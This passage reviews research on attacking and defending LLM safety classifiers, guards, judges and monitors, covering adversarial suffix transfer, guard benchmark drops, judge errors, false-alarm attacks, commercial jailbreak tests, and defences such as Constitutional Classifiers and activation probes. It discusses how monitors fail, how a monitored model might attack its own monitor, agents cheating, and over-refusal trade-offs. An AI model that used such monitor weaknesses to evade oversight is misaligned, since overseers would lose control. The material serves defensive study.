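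### Whether weak safety training is to blame

*AnchorRep* also concludes that the universality of some suffixes comes from insufficient safety training and is not a basic property of language models. Wertheizer and colleagues took 15 suffixes, each made for one request on one of five models, and attached them to 29 other requests. The suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time on Mistral (another passage in the paper gives 58%), 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B, and under 1% on Llama-3 and Vicuna.

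Vicuna fits this explanation poorly. It has had no preference optimisation, and Meade and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 12% of plain requests across five benchmarks, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. In *AnchorRep*'s tests, direct searches succeeded against Vicuna on 86% of requests. If weak safety training made suffixes universal, Vicuna should have behaved more like Mistral.

Vicuna also has universal suffixes. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests together, and it worked on 98% of new requests. They reached 84% on Llama2-7B-Chat, so preference optimisation doesn't rule out such suffixes either. The low rates in *AnchorRep* may mean only that a suffix made for a single request seldom works on other requests in those models.

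Mistral's high rate is also hard to interpret. Suffixes from a very brief search worked on 30% of other requests, and a search fifty times as long raised this only to 36%. Mistral may comply with many harmful requests when almost any odd text follows them, in which case optimising the suffix contributes little. Testing random text of the same length would help to show whether this is the case.

Transfer between requests varies enormously from model to model, but the data aren't enough to tell why, because the four models differ in base model, size and training data as well as in safety training. Meade and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, since they fine-tuned some models from the same base as Llama2-7B-Chat. Their results suggest that the type of safety training affects how easily a search succeeds, but not that enough safety training would eliminate universal strings.

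### Monitors related to the model they watch

A developer may want to build a monitor from the same base model as the model it monitors, because that base model is already available and handles the same kinds of text. But the two may then share weaknesses.

Research on chat models gives some support for this. Tan and colleagues found that strings optimised on a released model transfer best to models fine-tuned from it. If that also holds for monitors, a developer who fine-tunes a monitor from a public base model gets less protection from keeping the final weights secret. But strings do not always transfer after further training. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between base models and versions adapted with its own defence against suffix attacks. The rates for NeuralChat and Hermes-2, both derived from Mistral, also differ widely.

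There is less direct evidence on classifiers. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial prompts transferred from a pretrained language model to versions fine-tuned for classification. The refusal sentences that Feng and colleagues tested suggest that strings can also transfer between models with shared training data. A second guard trained on the same data as WildGuard-7B would probably be vulnerable to the same sentences, even with a different base model.

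A string made to break the monitored model would not necessarily fool a monitor built from the same base, because making one model comply and lowering the other's score are different tasks. If both models use the same internal signs of harm, a string that suppresses those signs could do both. But fine-tuning the monitor to classify text may teach it to use other signs, or to treat gibberish itself as suspicious.

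The case for a monitor built on a different base model is stronger when the monitored model is the suspected attacker. If the two share a base, anything the model could learn about its own weak points might also apply to the monitor. A different base should make that knowledge less useful, but this too is an inference, because none of these studies had a model attack its own monitor.

Choosing a monitor from a different model family is not enough. Suffixes from Llama-2 and Qwen worked on Zephyr more often than suffixes from Mistral, Zephyr's own base. A developer would do better to test each candidate with strings found on the monitored model, on the candidate's base and on unrelated models, and to count how many correct verdicts change when the string is added. If a related monitor keeps its correct verdicts and an unrelated one doesn't, the related one is the better choice on that evidence.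 The developer would also do well to check the training data, especially if the monitored model wrote some of the monitor's training examples, because Angell and colleagues found that training on even harmless answers can pass on shared weaknesses.

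## How safety classifiers and AI judges perform under attack

Researchers test safety classifiers either by running them on a fixed set of inputs written in advance or by letting an attacker use each result to choose the next input. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) calls these static and dynamic attacks. An attack in which a language model rewrites a harmful request is still static by this definition if the rewriting model never sees how the target responds.

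A fixed test takes few resources to run and allows a fair comparison between classifiers, but its result is an average over one set of inputs, and an attacker can try inputs outside that set. In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for the worst case. The suffix searches of 2023 and Anthropic's red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers were both adaptive. The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so withstanding a weak attacker is little evidence that a classifier is robust.

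### Ten guard models on a fixed test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is the broadest comparison of guard models covered here. It tested ten openly available guards on a fixed set of 1,445 single prompts and counted how often each guard gave the expected verdict. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations, and the other 145 were new.

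Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, with 85.3% of verdicts correct. WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B also scored above 80%, and the other seven scored between 38.0% and 62.4%. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored higher than those seven, at 64.7%, because 935 of the prompts were harmful.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones, far more than the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on ordinary chatbot conversations. The test used each guard's own verdicts and did not adjust thresholds to equalize false alarm rates, so the guards' results may differ partly because some developers made their guards more cautious.

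The result that attracted the most attention was the drop in scores between public and new prompts. Qwen3Guard fell 57.2 percentage points, from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points. But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with about 7% of the new ones (10 of 145), so a guard that passes nearly everything will score much worse on the new set even if it is equally bad at catching harm in both.

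The last two columns of the table show roughly how each guard did on the harmful prompts alone, based on Young's totals. They include a range because the paper does not give separate scores for the ten harmless new prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
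| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and still very large.

One explanation is that these guards had memorised the benchmarks. The public prompts had been online for some time, and a developer who collects training data from the internet can easily pick up those prompts or close copies of them. A guard trained on them would recognise the benchmark prompts without having learned much about harm in general.

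The other explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Many of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly, while Young wrote the new ones to hide it in the language of business or research. A guard that had never seen either set might well do worse on the new ones. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt that the paper displays as an attack asks what protects a company against social engineering, which a security trainer might want to know. Although the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, a guard that passes a question like this has not obviously made a mistake.

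Young acknowledges that the test can't prove memorisation. Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the style of the public ones would help to settle the question. Memorisation would be the better explanation if it missed the new prompts, but if it caught them as reliably as the public ones, the difficulty of the disguised requests would be more likely. Either way, a score on a public benchmark is poor evidence of how a guard will handle newly written attacks.

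Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap doesn't make it a good guard either, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. It caught more of the new ones than Qwen3Guard, but it also wrongly refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. In 11.1% of cases it gave no verdict and answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes with the harmful content it should have blocked. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of cases. A prompt answered this way gets through if the software around the guard blocks only on a clear "unsafe" verdict, but not if the software requires a clear "safe" one.

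A guard's accuracy can depend on the instructions the tester gives it. Young repeated the test on five guards with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1 point across the templates, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by almost 21, so a published score for a guard like ShieldGemma-2B depends partly on the template used.

### Rewording without an attacker

A guard can also change its verdict when nobody is trying to fool it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether six guards gave chatbot responses the same label after a language model had paraphrased them. The paraphrasing involved no harmful intent and no search for wording that would fool the guards, so the test gives an idea of how unstable their verdicts are without an attacker.

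In one paper's opening example, a guard gives the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98. A second refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", scores 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so the guard labels it unsafe. The word "unsafe" probably caused the low score, since that word alone was enough to trigger many guards in the calibration study described earlier.

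The researchers counted a response as flipped if at least one paraphrase of it received the opposite label. The flip rate was under 1% for every guard among responses the guard had first rated confidently safe. It ranged from 36% to 75%, depending on the guard, among responses rated confidently unsafe, and from 24% to 83% among ambiguous ones.

The imbalance is worrying because it suggests that a guard's confident "unsafe" verdict is much easier to flip than its confident "safe" verdict. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Several of the rates are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that the confidently unsafe group contained few responses. The same small model (Qwen 1.5, with 4 billion parameters) wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning. If it sometimes made a hateful remark milder, the changed verdict was correct. Since one flip counts against the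 whole set, a single bad paraphrase can make that set's result wrong.

Unusual styles produced the opposite error, false alarms about harmless text. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal documents or pirates, the larger Granite Guardian changed its verdict to unsafe on 18.9% of responses it had confidently rated safe, compared with 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases.

Consistency isn't a sufficient goal, though, because a guard that always answers "safe" is perfectly consistent. When Pinneri and Louizos retrained guards to give each paraphrase the average score of its set, their verdicts changed less often between paraphrases, but accuracy on a separate benchmark fell because the guards had started to rate nearly everything as safe.

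### Judges that count harmless answers as successes

Attack studies produce far more responses than people can read, so researchers usually have another model, called a judge, decide which ones are harmful. A judge does much the same work as an output classifier, and some guard models serve as both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human raters and concluded that the judges were about as reliable as a coin flip.

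The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open chat models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers treated ratings of 3 and above as harmful. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text but 53% in a caption.

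Moving the threshold would not have helped much. A good judge gives a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one in almost every pair. On one chat model's responses, the judge JailJudge did so in 48% to 64% of pairs, depending on the attack. At 48%, its scores were about as good as random ones at separating harmful responses from harmless ones.

These responses were difficult to judge, however, because the human raters saw only attack outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This screening removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. The four judges would do better on the full output of an attack, so the coin-flip result describes their performance only on responses that the fifth judge had flagged, rightly or wrongly.

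An attack study reports those same responses as successes. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) were harmful, though the paper prints the percentages the wrong way round. A study that relied on the fifth judge alone would have reported more than three false successes for every real one in this collection.

A judge's false flags distort results more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, collects up to 10,000 responses to a single request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a chat model never gave a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 answers would produce about ten false flags, and the attack would almost certainly count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision,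 the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

Adding more judges seems like an obvious remedy. To see whether it works, the researchers measured how far a panel agreed about each response. If $p$ is the share of judges that call the response harmful, the agreement score is

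$$S = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores about 0.19. High agreement turned out to be an unreliable sign of a correct verdict. On several kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The errors overlapped so much that when all the other judges were wrong about a response, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have stayed near 54%.

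The same concern applies to a developer who runs several monitors at once. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but could miss close to 10% if they tend to fail on the same actions. The attacks in this study did not target the four judges directly, so most of the judges' errors were ordinary mistakes.

### Harmless inputs that look harmful

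Most attacks on classifiers try to get harmful material through. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make guard models reject harmless images. They attacked four guards that read an image together with a user's text. The attack was adaptive, and the attacker had the guard's weights but could make only small changes to the image and did not know what the user would write.

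The researchers paired the altered pictures with realistic requests they had not used to prepare the attack. At the larger of two permitted levels of change, the guards flagged 76% to 86% of the altered pictures, compared with 0.4% or less of the originals. The researchers could also choose which type of violation a guard reported. In one test, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision reported violent crime for about 80% of the pictures.

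Pictures made for one guard set off the others less than 4% of the time, which the researchers attribute to differences in the parts of the guards that process images. Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect a guard against this attack much better than it protects chat models against some suffixes. Blurring or compressing the pictures helped only a little. For Llama Guard, with the smaller changes, it lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

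The experiment doesn't show how easily someone could do the same with text. Tokens don't allow many tiny changes the way pixels do, so an attacker would probably have to add visible gibberish or suspicious words to an otherwise innocent message. The false alarms over pirate talk and the word "unsafe" suggest that such an attack may not be very hard.

False alarms take up operators' time, which can cause them to miss real harm. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The operators receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. If they only have time to review 200 alerts chosen at random, they will find about 1.8 harmful actions on average, or 18% of the total, even though the monitor detected 90%.

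An operator who can't keep up with alerts will probably either raise the threshold, which causes more misses, or stop taking them seriously. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch the guard off. Anyone who can cause false alarms on purpose can make these outcomes more likely without getting a harmful input past the classifier. A test that measures only how much harm a monitor catches would not reveal this problem.

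### Four commercial systems compared

Commercial chatbots have systems of safeguards, which may include refusal training, classifiers on the input and output, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested such systems from four companies with static attacks. Most of the attacks were readable jailbreaks built from publicly known techniques. The researchers excluded searches for adversarial suffixes because these need repeated access to the target and cost too much to run at this scale.

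The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a library of techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The test used 360 requests for help with attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

The random search found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The red-teamer's attacks did far better, with 385 of the 500 working on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter account, estimates that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower bound, because a method that succeeds once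 in every few hundred attempts could still fail a thousand times in a row.

One small model, GPT-5.4-mini, ran three separate checks on each response: how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the response passed all three. The combined verdict matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so false successes of the kind *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes are unlikely to explain the results. But it missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73% and would not count as universal.

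In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so an attack that worked every time would have a measured success rate of only 67%. The judge may miss fewer when an answer complies fully, because the red-teamer's attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 included 10 universal ones for biology. There were none on Grok 4.5, which could be a real improvement, but it's hard to be sure how large with a judge that misses so many successes.

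The comparison doesn't measure how good the classifiers are, because an outside tester sees only the final answer. A refusal could come from the main model's own training, from an input classifier or from a monitor of its reasoning. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to layered defences, which is plausible, but nobody outside the companies could test this by switching off one layer at a time. Ranking systems by cost also leaves out false alarms, so a system that refused every request would rank first.

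A static test may also overestimate the strongest systems. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work where static ones stop making progress. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that expert attackers broke every system they tested, though the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The talk is undated, so it may not cover the two systems that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Still, it suggests that a universal jailbreak may exist even when testers haven't found one.

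Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, uses a different measure in its later *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a system breaks within one attempt at chemical or biological misuse. In November 2026, it reported rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The chemical rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should reduce the contamination that may have inflated Qwen3Guard's score.

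These rates are for a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safeguards in Gray Swan's tests weakened under sustained pressure.

Robustness measured in dollars per universal attack, hours of expert work or the chance that a single attempt succeeds can't be converted from one measure to another. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge or compare safeguards. GovAI asks companies to report results on shared benchmarks, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. The false alarm rate would show when a system has become robust by refusing too much.

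### The missing tests of monitors

Nearly all of these attackers are outside users who want harmful text or want a guard to reject someone else's input. Timm and colleagues used ordinary chat requests and did not let the models act as agents, and Young used single prompts. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* read answers to harmful requests. None of these studies measured how well a monitor judges a series of actions by an agent.

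Tests of agents show how the agents behave, but a test of a monitor would have to show whether it noticed that behavior. According to iAfrica, attackers who hid instructions in material an agent was reading took control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and of an open NVIDIA model 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

It's hard to predict a monitor's performance from the results on text. An agent that needs five steps to do harm gives its monitor five chances to catch it. If the monitor caught 30% of harmful steps and its errors were independent, it would catch at least one of the five about 83% of the time. But the errors would probably be related, since the steps come from the same agent and task, and each may look harmless without the others. The judges' shared mistakes also suggest that the actual rate would be well below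 83%.

A useful test would therefore need records of whole tasks, including pairs of tasks where the same command is permitted in one and harmful in the other. It would measure how many harmful tasks the monitor catches when limited to the number of alerts people have time to read. It would also need an attacker who adapts to the monitor. If the monitor watches an AI agent, the agent itself should sometimes be the attacker.

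## How safety classifiers are made harder to fool

The first defences against adversarial strings came from research on image classifiers. A developer can filter out strange inputs, alter every input before the model reads it, or train the model on examples of attacks. Researchers tested these defences mainly on chat models, but each could also protect a classifier or monitor.

### Early defences

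Adversarial strings are usually gibberish, so the simplest defence is a filter for improbable text. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would be 20. At a probability of 0.0001, it would be 10,000. A filter can still miss a short string in a long message, because adding ten tokens with a probability of 0.0001 to 190 with a probability of 0.05 raises the overall perplexity only to about 27. A filter can address this by checking the text in short windows.

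In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions of the filter on five chat models, and each caught at least 99% of the suffixes. The team then made the search favour fluent text as well. The best of the new strings worked on 52% of requests, but only 32% of them got past the windowed filter. However, the filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average, which is too many for a chatbot. They are also less effective against attacks written in fluent language (*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, 2025).

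Another approach is to alter the input so that the string no longer works. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, the attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. Paraphrasing also worsened the answers to ordinary requests. The paraphraser is also a model that an attacker can fool. With access to the weights of a different paraphraser, the researchers found an input that made it repeat an adversarial string word for word.

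Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, changed characters at random instead. Their method makes several copies of a prompt, alters a fixed share of the characters in each, runs the chat model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. They had found that changing a tenth of the characters in a suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, the probability that it fails against a vote of $N$ copies is

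$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the defence works 99.4% of the time when $\alpha = 0.8$ but only 3% of the time when $\alpha = 0.2$, because voting amplifies whichever result is more likely. A readable jailbreak still makes sense with a few misspellings, so its $\alpha$ is probably low. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes stop optimised strings well but give only moderate protection against plain-language attacks, and that they reduce ordinary performance too much.

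Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it the right response to each attack. It is the strongest defence for image classifiers, where an attack takes only a few gradient calculations. Searching for an adversarial suffix took thousands of model evaluations and could last hours, which made it impractical at every training step, so Jain and colleagues used attacks written by people instead. After this training, their model complied with 89% of plain harmful requests, down from 95%, but it still complied with 95% when they attached a suffix. A harsher version of the training left the model repeating the same token over and over.

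### Written rules and artificial examples

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that when a chat model was trained on successful attacks, the protection did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. The researchers instead trained separate classifiers, using many artificial examples rather than resource-intensive searches for attacks.

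The process starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, the rules allow explaining a high-school chemistry topic but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The allowed categories show the classifier where harm stops. Without them, it would be more likely to refuse anything that mentions chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers also add harmless text collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new data without waiting for people to collect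 real cases.

They use this data to fine-tune two language models as the input and output classifiers. The output classifier gives a score at every token, predicting from the text so far whether the complete response will be harmful. Once it has stopped a response, it can't take the decision back, and the training reflects this. Let $z_t$ be the raw score at token $t$. The prediction that the training corrects is

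$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \leq t} \sigma(z_s)$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. If the probabilities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so one false alarm counts against the classifier for the rest of a harmless response. The training doesn't use the maximum from the start because the maximum corrects only the highest-scoring token, which makes early learning unstable.

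Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to fool it, about 183 of whom were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They required one strategy for all the questions because a non-expert would need help with many steps. If someone needed ten answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time.

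After an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, no submission had answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One seemed to have done so, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical to use.

The team then built a version that needed less compute, this time for chemical weapons, with many more harmless categories. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. They tested the system on artificial jailbreaks built with techniques left out of the training data. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% with the chat model's own safety training to under 5% with the classifiers (4.4%, according to Anthropic's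 *Next generation constitutional classifiers*).

The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Performance on the jailbreaks improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of alteration, which suggests that developers can gain some robustness by using more computing power. But the test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so it did not measure performance against attackers who adapt to the classifiers.

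### Reading both sides at a lower cost

The disguises that got harmful text past the separate classifiers also made the main model perform worse. Its accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with another. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find a method that reduced the model's performance less.

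Their first change was to use an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt alone, then rereads the conversation as each batch of new tokens arrives. The existing input classifier did this well without special training. But a large classifier now had to read every response, which increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half.

To reduce compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small model checks every exchange, and the large one checks only those the small one flags. The small model can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, since its flags only send exchanges to the large model. If the small classifier uses a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and flags a tenth of the traffic, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large one on everything. Better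 software and newer models saved more, and the final cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

A cascade can't catch anything its first stage misses. If the first stage flagged 90% of harmful exchanges and the second flagged 95% of those, the system would catch about 86%. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming.

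### Using the main model's own activations

The final design replaces the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses the formula given earlier, $\sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$, where $\psi_t$ combines the activations from every layer of the main model at token $t$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion a small separate classifier takes.

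A simple probe would raise too many false alarms because a single odd token can produce a very high score. During training, the team averages the raw scores of the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left[W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right]$$

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 20, the average is −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08, although the token scoring 20 would give almost 1 on its own. If all 16 tokens score 2, the probability is 0.88. The probe therefore responds mainly to steady signs of harm rather than isolated spikes. In use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

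The labels cause another difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge every part of it. Imagine two responses with the same harmless opening, one of which later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 during the opening, since half of its examples with that opening have the label "harmful". To avoid this, the training gives each position a weight of

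$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The team used $\tau = 1$, which gives a position that scores 2 about 400 times the weight of one that scores −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty and learn from the place where the harm appears. A high score in a harmless response also gets a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid it. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, more attacks succeeded when the team left out the averaging or the weighting, or used fewer layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier that needs much more compute, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

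### Why a probe and a classifier make different mistakes

Combining the probe with an external classifier, a separate model that takes the text as input, gave the best results. Their scores on jailbreak attempts had a lower rank correlation than the scores of two external classifiers. An attack that one external classifier scored as harmless was therefore more likely to be scored as harmless by the other external classifier than by the probe.

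All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain the lower correlation. The two external classifiers are language models that have to work out the meaning of an exchange from its text. The probe reads activations that the main model computed while writing the answer. To answer a disguised harmful request usefully, the main model has to identify the real subject, and some trace of that subject may remain in its activations. An external classifier does not have to answer the request, so it may interpret the text literally. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the lower correlation.

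The final system uses the difference by averaging the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the classifier gives a disguised request a score of −1 but the probe gives it 4, the combined score is 1.75, a probability of 0.85. If a second external classifier replaced the probe and made the same mistake as the first, it would also give about −1, and averaging the two scores would leave the probability at 0.27. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier, where the two scores are combined.

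Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. This is plausible for disguised questions but doubtful for optimised suffixes, which Ben-Tov and colleagues found could dominate the activations just before the answer. A probe that reads every layer at every token would still be harder to fool than one that reads a single position. The attacks in the 7,000 exchanges were not aimed at the probe, so they can't show how it would do against an attacker searching for its weak points. A clearer test would be to give an attacker the weights of both models and compare how much effort it takes to fool them together and separately.

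### Four systems and a million exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each system in turn, starting with a rebuilt version of the first generation. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows each system's compute use relative to the first generation.

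| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 |

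The drop in compute is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Even if the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, the last would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The team also changed the test for the two later systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards and showing participants sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the low rates for those systems are somewhat stronger evidence of robustness than they appear.

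Even a low refusal rate stops many exchanges when traffic is heavy. Out of a million exchanges, a classifier with a refusal rate of 0.38% would stop 3,800, and one with a rate of 0.05% would stop 500. The 2025 prototype, at 44%, would have stopped 440,000. Nearly all of these exchanges would be harmless, since few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon.

For any one classifier, catching more harm means accepting more refusals. Suppose a classifier could run at a refusal rate of either 0.05% or 0.38%, and 100 out of a million exchanges were harmful. If it caught 94 of them at the lower rate and 97 at the higher one, the three extra catches would require about 3,300 extra refusals, or 1,100 each. An operator might accept that many refusals to stop someone from building a weapon, but not to stop an insult.

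The 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measurements. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals caused by classifiers for chemical weapons, measured on a sample of conversations. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged for all four kinds of weapon. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% in the table, about a third, is a fairer comparison. The new system also refuses more than the two-stage cascade did. In their conference abstract, Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade as the production system and report that its refusal rate was 0.036%.

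### What the attackers did not find, and what others did

Participants in the bounty programme found four attacks on the rebuilt first-generation system that each got the model to answer all eight questions. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own estimate. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the two-stage cascade or the final system. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

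More skilled attackers may do better against the final system than the bounty participants did. The bounty for the cascade covered 569,000 queries without turning up what the experts found, and the bounty for the final system covered only 198,000. The final system may still be better protected than the cascade. In a later comparison, FAR.AI found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 either, though it could not show how much of that was due to classifiers.

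The tests also covered only questions about weapons, in conversations with a chatbot. Weapons are a relatively easy subject for a classifier because the forbidden knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. The line is much harder to draw in computer security, where the same question may come from a defender or an attacker. The constitution can describe other subjects, but each would need its own tests, especially for false alarms. The participants used only the system's ordinary interface, so the tests did not cover attacks by someone with the classifiers' weights or by the monitored model itself.

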